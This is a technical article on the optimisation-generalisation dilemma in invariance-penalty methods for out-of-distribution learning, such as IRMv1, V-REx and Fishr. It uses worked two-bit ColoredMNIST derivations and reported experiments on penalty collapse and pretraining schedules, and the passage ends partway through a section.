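# The optimisation-generalisation dilemma in out-of-distribution learning

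## Training across several environments, and the penalties used

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on data whose distribution differs from that of its training data. Ordinary training assumes that later examples will come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the training examples. When that assumption fails, accuracy can fall below the level of guessing. One family of methods collects training data under several sets of conditions and adds a penalty to the training objective when the model behaves differently across them. These penalties are simple to define but make training difficult, a problem researchers call the optimisation-generalisation dilemma.

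An *environment* is a dataset collected under one set of conditions, such as in one hospital or one country. A model is trained on several environments and tested on a new one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) opens with the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. People mostly photograph cows on green pasture and camels in the desert. A network that labels green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel" scores well on such pictures but fails on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is an *invariant feature* because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The background is a *shortcut*, or spurious feature, because its relation to the label changes. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's. That difference is the only evidence in the data that grass is not part of being a cow. Pooling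 and shuffling the two sets, which is common practice, discards this evidence. The makers of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, deliberately mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which chooses the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples, whichever environment each came from. This objective does not distinguish stable predictors from unstable ones. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with a regression small enough to solve by hand. Let X1 be random with variance σ², let Y be X1 plus noise of the same variance, and let X2 be Y plus noise of variance 1. X1 is then a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of it. A regression on X1 alone gives it a weight of 1 in every environment. Least squares on both inputs gives X1 the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X2 the weight σ²/(σ² + 1),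 so X2 gets a weight of 0.91 in an environment where σ² = 10 and 0.95 where σ² = 20. These weights are correct within each environment, because X2 predicts Y better than X1 does there. But if something else sets X2 in a new environment, the error has no upper limit.

More data of the same kind would not stop the model from relying on the shortcut. Neither would minimising the loss in the worst training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the solution this gives is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses, and if every environment favours the shortcut, no reweighting will remove it. Apart from any gain in accuracy, a model may also rely on a shortcut because it is easier to learn. A large green area is simpler to detect than the outline of an animal, and among the many solutions that fit the training data, gradient descent tends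 to end at a simple one.

### ColoredMNIST and the two-bit model

Much of the work on the dilemma starts from one artificial dataset, ColoredMNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built so that ERM would fail on it. Give each MNIST image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. Then choose a colour, red or green, by copying the final label and flipping the copy with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. The result is this:

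| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agrees with digit shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Label agrees with colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

A quarter of the labels contradict the shape, so a shape-only classifier can reach at most 75% accuracy. A colour-only classifier gets 85% on average in training and 10% at test. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM got 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. Its training accuracy is above the 85% possible from colour alone, presumably because it also memorised some of the flipped labels. The same network trained on grey images got 73.0% at test. Later work uses this kind of result as an *oracle*, a reference that relies on information unavailable in practice, in this case a copy of the data without the shortcut.

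To simplify the algebra, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, replace each image with two bits, x1 for shape and x2 for colour. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each bit is a copy of Y with independent random flips. The flips can be described by the correlation between each bit and Y, which equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability that they agree. The correlation of x1 with Y, written ρ, is fixed, while the correlation of x2 with Y, written s_e, varies with the environment e. In this notation, ColoredMNIST has ρ = 0.5, with s_e equal to 0.6 and 0.8 in the training environments and −0.8 at test.

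A predictor on two bits is just four numbers, one for each input pattern. The problem is symmetric under flipping all the signs, so it is natural to look at *odd* predictors, those with f(−x) = −f(x). That leaves two free numbers, f(1,1) and f(1,−1). Setting a to half their sum and b to half their difference gives

f = a·x1 + b·x2

for every odd predictor, so the linear form loses nothing. Here a is the reliance on shape and b the reliance on colour. The loss is ½(f − Y)². Given the label, the flips in x1 and x2 are independent, so the average of x1·x2 is ρ·s_e, and the average loss in environment e (its *risk*) works out as

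R_e = ½[1 + a² + b² − 2aρ + 2b·s_e·(aρ − 1)].

Minimising the average of this over the two training environments gives a ≈ 0.29 and b ≈ 0.60. Kamath and colleagues tabulate the same ERM solution by its outputs, which are 0.889 when both bits are +1 and −0.308 when the shape bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1. The output always has the same sign as the colour bit. The loss is 0.27 and 0.17 in the two training environments and 0.985 at test, about twice the 0.5 loss of a predictor that always outputs zero. The shape-only predictor, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, has a loss of 0.375 in all three environments.

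In this model, no predictor has a lower worst-case loss than the shape-only predictor. For a fixed predictor, R_e is linear in s_e, so the average of its losses at s_e = 0.8 and s_e = −0.8 equals its loss at s_e = 0. There, colour is pure noise and no predictor has a loss below 0.375. Every predictor therefore has a loss of at least 0.375 in at least one of the two environments, and the shape-only predictor has a loss of exactly 0.375 in both.

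Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove a general version that does not need linearity. Their condition is that for every possible environment there is a modified one, also possible, in which the input carries no information about the label beyond the invariant feature. For animal pictures, the modified environment might show the same dog in the same light and wind, but in front of a green screen. Under that condition, predicting from the invariant feature is optimal in the worst case. The condition would fail if people only ever photographed animals in their natural habitat, because the background would always add information and ignoring it would be a mistake. Whether invariance is worth enforcing thus depends on which environments one expects to meet, which one cannot determine from any training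 set.

### From the invariant ideal to IRMv1

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, splits the model into a *representation* Φ, which computes features from the input, and a *classifier* w, which turns the features into a prediction. The ideal is a representation on top of which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment at once:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: for every e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower R_e.

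For squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), this means that the average label, given the features, must be the same in every environment. In the two-bit model, if Φ keeps only colour, the best weight on colour is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If Φ keeps only shape, the best weight is 0.5 in both. Kamath and colleagues show that just two predictors satisfy the full constraint in this model, the shape-only one and the one that always outputs zero. The shape-only predictor has the lower loss of the two, so it is selected. The environments must differ for this to work, because if s_e were the same in both, colour would also appear invariant and no method of this kind could rule it out.

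The ideal is a two-level problem. The outer level searches over representations. The inner level checks the constraint for each candidate by finding the best classifier for it in each environment, which requires a separate training run. A deep network takes many thousands of outer steps, and each one changes the representation, so the inner classifiers become out of date. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by relaxing the problem in several steps.

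"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraint that w be optimal in each environment with a penalty. It adds λ·D(w, Φ, e) to the loss for each environment, where D measures how far w is from optimal there and λ, the *penalty weight*, sets how much that distance counts.

The choice of D needs care. For a linear classifier and squared loss there is a formula for the best classifier in each environment, and the obvious D is the squared distance from w to it. This behaves badly. Suppose the representation multiplies the shortcut by a small number c. As c shrinks towards zero, which is the direction one wants, the best classifier makes up for it with a weight that grows like 1/c, so the distance explodes; at exactly c = 0 it drops to nothing. No gradient method could find its way to such a point. The formula contains a matrix inverse, and multiplying it out gives a better measure,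 the amount by which w violates the equations that define the least-squares solution:

D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]·w − E[Φ·Y]‖²

where E is the average over environment e. This is smooth in c and has its minimum at c = 0.

The penalty can still be shrunk towards zero without changing the predictions, by multiplying the features by a small γ and dividing the classifier w by γ. Fixing w and training only the representation Φ prevents this. Any nonzero w will do, since Φ can absorb the difference. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, for linear predictors, a single number is enough, so they set w = 1.0. The output of Φ is then the prediction itself.

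Finally, with squared loss and a single number w, the quantity inside D is the derivative of the risk with respect to w at w = 1. That derivative exists for other losses too, including cross-entropy, so the same recipe covers them. The result is the practical method, IRMv1:

minimise Σ_e R_e(Φ) + λ·Σ_e [d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]².

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a common factor slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment. If no such rescaling would lower the loss in any environment, the penalty is zero.

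*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes three successive versions of the problem. The first is the ideal, the second keeps a hard constraint but tests only rescaling, and the third, IRMv1, softens that constraint into a penalty. Most of the constraint's strength is lost between the first and second versions. The ideal compares the predictor with every possible classifier on its features, whereas the later versions compare it only with rescaled copies of itself, and some predictors that use the shortcut pass this weaker test.

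For the two-bit model the IRMv1 derivative has a closed form. Call it g_e. Differentiating the average of ½(w·f − Y)² with respect to w and setting w = 1 gives

g_e = E[(f − Y)·f] = E[f²] − E[f·Y].

Put in f = a·x1 + b·x2. Since x1² = x2² = 1 and the average of x1·x2 is ρ·s_e, the first term is a² + b² + 2ab·ρ·s_e. The second is aρ + b·s_e. Subtracting, and collecting what multiplies s_e:

**g_e = a² + b² − aρ + b·s_e·(2aρ − 1).**

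The IRMv1 penalty is the sum of g_e² over the training environments. At the shape-only solution, a = ρ and b = 0, each g_e is ρ² − ρ² = 0, as it should be. Each g_e is also zero at a = b = 0, which matters a good deal when training starts from small random weights.

At the ERM solution, g_e is about +0.042 where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and −0.042 where it agrees 90% of the time. A positive value means that the outputs are too large, so the pooled predictor is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. These errors cancel under ERM because it minimises only the average loss. IRMv1 detects the shortcut solely by squaring each g_e before adding, which prevents the cancellation. The two squares add up to only 0.0036, compared with an average loss of 0.22, so λ has to be large before the penalty has much effect.

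### The other penalties

Later methods keep the recipe and change what they compare. Nearly all of them fit one form:

average loss over the training environments + λ × penalty.

Setting λ = 0 gives ERM. This form is now conventional. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) uses it to describe risk extrapolation for engineering data, and *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses it as the general model of methods that work on gradients. Some papers sum the losses instead of averaging them, or write β for λ, which changes only the scale of the penalty weight. Below, m is the number of training environments, θ is the network's weights, and G_e is the gradient of R_e with respect to θ, the direction in weight space in which the loss in environment e rises fastest.

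**V-REx** (variance risk extrapolation) makes the losses in the different environments equal:

penalty = variance over e of R_e.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) explains that a model that relies on colour has a lower loss where colour is more reliable, so unequal losses are a sign of the shortcut. Making them equal can mean deliberately making the model worse in some environments. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) show that the gradient of the V-REx objective multiplies each G_e by 1 + 2λ·(R_e − average risk). At the ERM solution of the two-bit model, the losses are 0.27 and 0.17. Once λ exceeds about 10, the factor for the easier environment is negative, and training works against accuracy there. V-REx needs this effect to stop the model from using colour. But if one environment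 simply has noisier labels, equal losses are the wrong target, and the method can force equally bad predictions everywhere. IRMv1 handles that case better, though V-REx is better when the mix of inputs shifts between environments.

**IGA** (inter-environment gradient alignment), from Koyama and Yamaguchi, makes the environments agree on how the weights should change:

penalty = (1/m)·Σ_e ‖G_e − average gradient‖².

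The gradient-variance penalty is based on imagining that the model is adapted to each environment by one small gradient step. If all the gradients are equal, the adapted models are equal too, and knowing the environment would add nothing to the prediction. However, equal gradients don't guarantee the right predictor. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's linear example, the penalty is zero when the invariant feature has twice its correct weight. Their full objective corrects this by measuring the loss after one further gradient step, which the common form omits. They also report that estimates of the gradient variance from small batches were too noisy, so they could train a good invariant predictor only by using the full dataset at every step. This prevented them from applying the method to larger image collections.

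**Fish** rewards gradients that point the same way:

penalty = −(average over pairs of environments i, j of G_i·G_j).

A small step of size α down the gradient of environment i changes the loss in environment j by about −α·G_i·G_j, so a large inner product means that the step lowers the loss in both environments. The inner product also grows when the gradients get longer, which makes it a looser measure of agreement than the angle between them. Differentiating it takes a lot of computation, so in practice Fish uses a lighter scheme that takes ordinary steps in one environment after another and then moves the weights part of the way to where those steps ended. Papers disagree on whether this scheme does what the formula describes. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), which introduced Fish, tracked the cosine between the gradients of different environments on one synthetic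 and five real datasets, and found it higher at convergence than under ERM on all six. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* looked at ColoredMNIST and at PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings, and found that the angles fluctuated considerably and the gradients agreed less than under ERM. Both reports may be right, since the datasets differ, but in that case a result for Fish does not necessarily apply to the penalty above.

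**Fishr** compares the spread of the gradients, where IGA and Fish compare their averages. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compute a gradient for each single example, take the variance of every component within each environment to get a vector v_e, and make these vectors match:

penalty = (1/m)·Σ_e ‖v_e − average of the v_e‖².

Fishr matches the variance of the gradients across environments. Because this variance approximates the curvature of the loss, matching it is meant to give the loss a similar shape around the final weights in every environment. Ramé and colleagues usually apply the penalty to the last layer only, to save computation. Fishr overlaps with V-REx more than its formula suggests. For the constant term in the classifier, they prove that the Fishr penalty is exactly a difference between mean squared errors, which makes it V-REx with another loss.

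**CLOvE** (calibration loss over environments) asks for honest confidence in every environment. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases where it is 70% confident, it is right 70% of the time. For a dataset of n examples, let r_i be the confidence of the prediction on example i, let c_i be 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let k be a kernel, a function that is large when its two arguments are close. Then

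penalty = Σ_e (1/n²)·Σ_i,j (c_i − r_i)·(c_j − r_j)·k(r_i, r_j), with i and j running over the examples of environment e.

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), which introduced the method, shows that the penalty reaches its minimum exactly when the classifier is calibrated in all the training environments. This is closely linked to IRM, because if an output of 0.7 corresponds to the same label frequency in every environment, the output is itself a feature whose relation to the label does not change. Such a penalty should count against the ERM predictor in the two-bit model, which is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other.

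**Spectral decoupling** is the odd one out, because it does not compare environments at all. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, it penalises the size of the network's logits, the raw outputs before their conversion into probabilities:

penalty = average over the training examples of f(x)².

This penalty targets *gradient starvation*, in which an easy feature can bring the training loss down so quickly that little gradient remains for learning anything else. Keeping the outputs small prevents the model from relying on one feature alone. The method needs only one training set and is not strictly an invariance penalty, but it has the same form and, in the experiments, many of the same difficulties.

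These methods are not fully independent of one another. Zhang and colleagues also analyse MAML-IRM, which takes trial gradient steps in one environment and tests them in another. They find that its objective is, to a first approximation, a mixture of V-REx and Fish, so they leave it out of their experiments.

With favourable settings the recipe works on ColoredMNIST. IRMv1 reached 66.9% at test and V-REx 68.7%, against 17.1% for ERM, although in both cases the experimenters chose the settings using test accuracy. In practice, researchers first train with the penalty off or low, then raise it on a schedule that they have to tune. Zhang and colleagues examined nine published methods, most of them described above, and concluded that the penalties are "too strong to optimize reliably or too weak to achieve their goals". They found both problems on the same dataset, although the first calls for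 a smaller λ and the second for a larger one. Training from random initial weights failed at every penalty weight they tried. When they started from a network that already had the right solution, even the largest penalty weight in their search did not keep it there.

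## Why a strong penalty stops the network from learning

A predictor that outputs zero for every input has learned nothing about any environment, yet its V-REx and IRMv1 penalties are both zero. In the two-bit model, its squared loss is 0.5 in every environment, so the variance of the losses, which is the V-REx penalty, is zero. The IRMv1 penalty is zero because multiplying an output of zero by any factor still gives zero, so no rescaling lowers the loss.

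When Arjovsky and colleagues proposed IRMv1, they noticed that the zero predictor has no penalty, but they expected the ordinary loss term to rule it out. The shape-only predictor also has no penalty, and its loss is lower. But gradient descent may not reach it, because training normally starts with small random weights, which are close to the zero predictor.

### The trap with a single feature

The problem already appears in a model with one adjustable number. Take the two-bit model, leave colour out, and let f = c·x1, where x1 is the shape bit and its correlation with the label is ρ = 0.5. Every environment then has the same loss, ½(c² − c + 1), and the same IRMv1 derivative, c² − 0.5c. Since all the environments contribute equally, it is enough to look at one:

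J(c) = ½(c² − c + 1) + λ(c² − 0.5c)².

The right answer is c = 0.5, which minimises the first term and makes the second zero. But the second term is also zero at c = 0, and it is positive in between. To see when this matters, differentiate and factorise:

J′(c) = (c − 0.5)·(4λc² − λc + 1).

The first factor gives the right answer. The second has real roots only if λ is at least 16, and they are

c = [1 ± √(1 − 16/λ)] / 8.

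When λ is below 16, J falls all the way from c = 0 to c = 0.5, so gradient descent has no difficulty. When λ is above 16, J has a false minimum at the smaller root and a peak at the larger root, which lies between the false minimum and the right answer.

| λ | False minimum at c = | Barrier top at c = | J at the false minimum | J at the barrier top | J at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | none | – | – | 0.375 |
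| 100 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.497 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.249 | 0.500 | 4.3 | 0.375 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 39.5 | 0.375 |

With λ = 100, a model that starts at c = 0.05 moves backwards, to 0.010. Close to zero, the loss pushes c upwards with a constant slope of about ½, while the penalty pushes it down with a slope of about λc/2. The two balance at c = 1/λ, the false minimum. A larger λ moves this minimum closer to zero and raises the barrier. The penalty at the top of the barrier is about λ/256, while crossing it lowers the loss by only 0.125 in total. At λ = 10,000, gradient noise is very unlikely to carry a model over.

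The penalty prevents the model from learning the feature properly even though the feature is invariant and the data contain no other feature that could serve as a shortcut. A more reliable feature does not help. For a general ρ, the barrier appears once λ exceeds 4/ρ², so the threshold falls to 4 when the feature predicts the label perfectly.

In the example, the false minimum f = 0.010·x1 has the right sign, so its accuracy is 75%, the same as for f = 0.5·x1. A real network's output also contains things besides the shape bit, such as a constant offset and what remains of its random starting weights. When the learned signal has shrunk to 1/λ, these leftovers can decide the sign of the output, and accuracy falls to chance. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* reports this failure in an independent attempt to reproduce the ColoredMNIST result. The most common cause of failure was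 weighting the penalty too heavily. The network then gave the same output for every image, accuracy stayed at 50% in all environments, and training never recovered. When the penalty was too light, the network behaved as under ERM, with training accuracy above 80% and test accuracy around 10%.

The example does not carry over to V-REx. With one invariant feature, the losses are equal across environments for every c, so the V-REx penalty is zero everywhere and there is no barrier. Adding colour does not create a barrier near zero either. If a is the reliance on shape and b the reliance on colour, the V-REx penalty for the ColoredMNIST correlations is 0.01·b²·(1 − 0.5a)². This is zero whenever b is zero, so in principle the model could learn shape without incurring a penalty. Networks trained with V-REx from random weights nevertheless fail about as badly as those trained with IRMv1, so the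 two-bit analysis alone cannot explain their failure. A plausible cause is that a network early in training cannot adjust its reliance on shape and colour separately. Any change that makes it more predictive also makes its losses slightly unequal, and at the usual penalty weights a tiny inequality is enough to disrupt learning. With λ = 10,000 and two environments whose losses lie 0.0001 above and below their average, V-REx multiplies the first environment's gradient by 3 and the second's by −1.

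Under IRMv1, the zero predictor has zero penalty no matter how many environments are collected. In the two-bit model, the combinations of a and b that give zero penalty in one environment form an ellipse, which passes through a = b = 0 however reliable colour is in that environment. Arjovsky and colleagues drew the corresponding picture for linear models with more inputs, where the ellipses become ellipsoids. They concluded that the objective is non-convex and that the result depends on where training starts.

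### A proof for a small network

In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove that the same thing happens in a two-layer convolutional network. They represent the two-bit model as images with two patches, each a vector of length d. The first patch is the sum of a shape signal and a colour signal, each a fixed direction multiplied by the corresponding bit. The second patch is random noise at right angles to both signals.

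The network has a set of filters for each of the two classes. It multiplies each patch by each filter and passes the results through an activation function. The output is the average response of one class's filters minus the average response of the other's. The filters start from random values with standard deviation σ₀, and training updates them while keeping the output weights fixed. The loss is the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy.

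In this set-up, a filter at any moment in training is the sum of its random starting value, some amount of the shape direction, some amount of the colour direction, and a mixture of the noise patches. Chen and colleagues call the shape and colour amounts γ_inv and γ_spu, which measure how far the network has learned each feature.

Their Theorem 4.2 concerns training with IRMv1 from the random start. It assumes that:

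- the penalty weight is at least 1/(σ₀·m^{3/2}), where m is the number of training environments;
- the starting weights are very small, with a limit on σ₀ that tightens as the filters become longer or more numerous;
- the noise shrinks at least as fast as 1/d²;
- the patches are long enough and the filters numerous enough for averages over them to be reliable.

Under these conditions, the IRMv1 derivatives of all the environments become arbitrarily small with high probability. At that point γ_inv and γ_spu are both o(1), so they vanish in the limit that the assumptions describe. The penalty is then close to zero, but the network has learned neither shape nor colour. The number of steps this takes is proportional to 1/λ, so a heavier penalty suppresses learning sooner.

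The condition on λ has a counterpart in the one-feature example, where the penalty outweighs the loss once c is greater than 1/λ. The penalty therefore pushes a model that starts at c = σ₀ back towards zero if λ is greater than 1/σ₀ and the model starts below the barrier. The theorem has the same dependence on the starting size, with an extra factor for the number of environments. For σ₀ = 0.01 and two environments, the theorem's minimum is λ ≈ 35, far below the weights that experimenters use on ColoredMNIST.

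It is less clear how much this proves about larger networks, because the output layer is fixed, the starting weights are smaller than many practitioners would choose, and the theorem covers only penalties above the threshold. It does establish that the collapse isn't an artefact of reducing the model to a single number, and it holds for any number of environments. Chen and colleagues also simulated the network with the ColoredMNIST correlations and found the predicted result when they used no pretraining. The result depends on the starting point as well as the penalty, since they also prove that once ERM has trained a network with a linear activation until both features have settled, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the shape feature and weakens the colour feature.

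### From the ERM solution to the invariant one

The obvious remedy is to pretrain with ERM, which moves the network away from zero to a solution that relies mostly on the shortcut. The penalty then has to move the network from there to the invariant solution, which is difficult for other reasons.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the penalties of IRMv1, V-REx and spectral decoupling as heat maps over the two free outputs of a version of the two-bit model. In this version, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Each map marks a random start near zero, the ERM solution and the invariant solution. All three penalties are low around zero, which Zhang and colleagues take as the reason random starts do so poorly. Between the ERM solution and the invariant solution they found long, narrow ravines, and the penalty often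 rose along the path from one to the other.

At those correlations, the ERM solution has a ≈ 0.67 and b ≈ 0.28. Squaring and adding the two derivatives from the IRMv1 formula gives a penalty of about 0.000026 there. The invariant solution, a = 0.8 and b = 0, has a penalty of zero, but the lowest path between them crosses a ridge where the penalty is about 0.000074, nearly three times its starting value. The average loss also rises along the way, from 0.150 to 0.180. A model starting at the ERM solution would therefore have to increase both the loss and the penalty at once, which gradient descent does not do, whatever the penalty weight.

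The ColoredMNIST correlations are kinder. There, the penalty does fall continuously along one route from the ERM solution to the shape-only solution, but the route is curved:

| Point on the route | Reliance on shape, a | Reliance on colour, b | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM solution | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.0036 |
| | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.0018 |
| | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.0006 |
| | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
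| Shape-only solution | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

To move from the ERM solution to the shape-only solution while keeping the penalty low, the network has to raise its reliance on shape above the final value while it still uses colour, then lower that reliance again. Halfway along the straight line between the two solutions, the penalty is 0.013, more than three times its value at the ERM solution. The curved route follows the floor of a narrow ravine. At the shape-only solution, the penalty curves about 220 times as sharply across the ravine as along it. Gradient descent therefore has to take small steps to avoid bouncing between the walls, and these steps make very slow progress along the floor.

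The V-REx penalty forms a ravine whose floor is the line b = 0, where the penalty is zero, so only the ordinary loss moves the model along that line. Spectral decoupling instead penalises the size of the outputs, so its penalty is a single bowl with its lowest point at zero output. A large enough penalty weight pulls any pretrained model back towards the zero predictor.

The two-bit maps show a model with only two numbers, and a network with hundreds of thousands of weights may have ways around a ridge that this model lacks. Still, the maps make it less surprising that a modest change in the starting point can change the outcome.

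### How much pretraining

Zhang and colleagues measured this dependence on ColoredMNIST. They trained networks with nine methods: IRMv1, V-REx, IGA, Fish, Fishr, CLOvE, spectral decoupling, and two that do not add an invariance penalty, RSC and LfF. RSC masks the features with the largest gradients during training, and LfF reweights the examples to favour features other than the easiest one. For each method they tried five penalty weights, or the nearest equivalent setting, and pretrained with ERM for 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs. They chose the penalty weight and the stopping time using test accuracy. This would be invalid for estimating how well a method works in practice, but here it strengthens the negative result, because each method had the best settings the search could find.

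With no pretraining, all nine methods failed at all five settings. With pretraining, the result depended on the number of epochs, and differently for different methods. Too many epochs could cost more than 20 percentage points. For six of the methods, Zhang and colleagues also give the best test accuracy from each kind of start, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Random start | ERM pretraining, best length |
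|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.8% | 65.5% |
| CLOvE | 43.9% | 63.7% |
| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% |

ERM reached 27.3% and the oracle 72.1%. Even with the best length of pretraining, every method fell short of the oracle, and pretraining did not improve IGA at all.

The scores in the random-start column are close to what an untrained network would get by guessing. The search included stopping after zero epochs, so a score near 50% is little evidence of learning. The penalty weights ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 for most of the methods in the table, and from 10 to 1,000 for spectral decoupling, so "every penalty weight" covers only strong penalties. A weight near zero would have let the network learn, but it would have learned the shortcut, as ERM does.

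The comparison between the columns also somewhat favours pretraining. The experimenters could choose among five pretraining lengths, which gave them five times as many chances to find a good test score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of 14 to 20 points. Nearly all of these runs used the full dataset for each step, and smaller batches can change the result.

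### Switching the penalty on late

The original IRM code keeps the penalty weight at 1 for the first 190 of 501 steps, then raises it in one jump to a value on the order of 100,000. From then on, it also divides the whole objective by the penalty weight to keep the gradients from becoming enormous.

This division does not move the minima. In plain gradient descent, it would be equivalent to cutting the learning rate by the same factor. The code uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a constant factor eventually cancels out. But at Adam's default settings that average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, and only 311 remain after the switch. The size of the later steps therefore still depends on how large the gradients were before the switch, so changing λ also changes the effective learning rate.

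In the one-feature example, ERM takes c steadily from 0 to 0.5. Once c has passed 0.25, it is beyond the barrier for every λ, so one can switch on a penalty of any strength without harm, and waiting longer does no damage. Chen and colleagues likewise expect IRMv1 to do better the longer ERM has trained the invariant feature, but their theory does not explain why Zhang and colleagues lost 20 points by waiting too long.

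Memorisation is also part of the explanation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which introduced V-REx, examined the timing of the switch to a strong penalty on ColoredMNIST. In the first few epochs the network reached about 85% accuracy in training and 15% at test, as expected from a model that relies on colour. Its accuracy on grey images kept improving after that, so it was still learning something useful about shape. Later, training accuracy rose above the 85% possible from colour alone, so the network had begun to memorise individual images.

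Memorisation makes the penalties useless. When the network fits nearly every training label, the loss in each environment is close to zero. The losses are therefore nearly equal, which makes the V-REx penalty tiny. Their derivatives are also small, so the IRMv1 penalty nearly vanishes too. In an experiment that trained with ERM alone for a long time, both penalties fell to very low values although neither was part of the objective. A penalty switched on at this stage has almost no effect, even if the network still relies on colour for every new image. Chen and colleagues seem to have met the same problem, since they cut ERM pretraining short on the original ColoredMNIST to prevent overfitting.

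The switch therefore has to fall within a window. If it comes too early, the penalty drives the network to a constant output, and if it comes too late, the network has already found another way to make the penalty small. In the V-REx experiments, the best time was around 100 epochs for that network and learning rate. The choice was described as "essential for good performance", which seems fair given how much performance dropped on either side. Changing the weight gradually is not necessarily safer. The V-REx experiments also included an exponential schedule, which gave significantly worse test accuracy than a single jump, though still above 50%. In *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a gradual increase from zero did work, with test accuracy above 60%, but the results varied a good deal with the random seed. The paper concluded that the first stage has to be effectively ERM,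 and that the shape of the increase matters less.

A late switch replaces one hard choice with several that depend on each other. The best moment to switch depends on how fast the network learns and memorises, which in turn depend on its size, the learning rate and the amount of weight decay. The random search for V-REx settings varied the switch between 50 and 250 steps, the penalty weight between 100 and 1,000,000, and the total length of training between 201 and 601 steps. If only a small part of that space gives good results, one needs a reliable way to recognise them, and test accuracy is not available in a real application.

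*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* suggests raising the penalty when the network begins to overfit. This rule needs no test data, because overfitting can be detected from a growing gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on held-out examples with the same mix of colours. On ColoredMNIST, raising the penalty when this gap began to grow gave the best test results. However, the rule came from studying those same runs, and the paper says that it needs a trial on another task. The rule also assumes that the network learns the invariant feature before it begins to memorise, as it does on ColoredMNIST. Where the invariant feature is much harder to learn than a digit's shape, overfitting may begin first, and then there would be no right time to raise the penalty.

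## Why the penalty fails to hold the right solution

To test the second half of the dilemma separately from the first, Zhang and colleagues started the network from the right solution. They trained it on a copy of ColoredMNIST without colour, which gives a test accuracy of about 72%, and then continued training on the coloured images with the penalty on. Each method used the largest penalty weight in its search range: 1,000 for spectral decoupling, and 100,000 for IRMv1, V-REx, IGA, Fishr and CLOvE. Test accuracy drifted away from its starting value under all six methods, whereas an effective penalty would have kept the network close to where it began. Zhang and colleagues left out three other methods because Fish had failed to learn the task and accuracy fell too fast under RSC and LfF.

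The network drifted towards colour, which predicts the training labels better than shape does. Zhang and colleagues allow that the penalty may be too weak to outweigh what the network gains from colour, or that the constraint behind the penalty may have wrong solutions, meaning predictors that use the shortcut and still incur no penalty. Their experiment does not show which explanation applies, but the two-bit model is small enough to check both.

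### How much colour a finite penalty lets in

Take the ColoredMNIST correlations, ρ = 0.5 with s_e = 0.8 and 0.6, and start from the shape-only predictor, a = 0.5 and b = 0. Hold a fixed and let in a little colour. The average loss is then

0.375 − 0.525b + ½b²,

so it falls in proportion to b from the first trace of colour. The IRMv1 derivative is g_e = b² − 0.5·s_e·b. For small b one can drop the b² term, and the average of g_e² over the two environments is then 0.125b². Halving b halves the gain in loss but quarters the penalty, so for a small enough b the gain always wins. The total is lowest at

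b = 0.525 / (1 + 0.25λ),

which is 0.15 at λ = 10 and 0.02 at λ = 100.

This estimate flatters the penalty, because a real network can change its reliance on shape at the same time. By raising a slightly as b grows, it can follow the floor of the narrow ravine in the IRMv1 penalty and let in far more colour for the same penalty. With both weights free, the minimum is in a quite different place:

| λ | Colour weight if a stays at 0.5 | Minimum with both free: a | Minimum with both free: b | Test loss at that minimum |
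|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 0.00002 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.38 |

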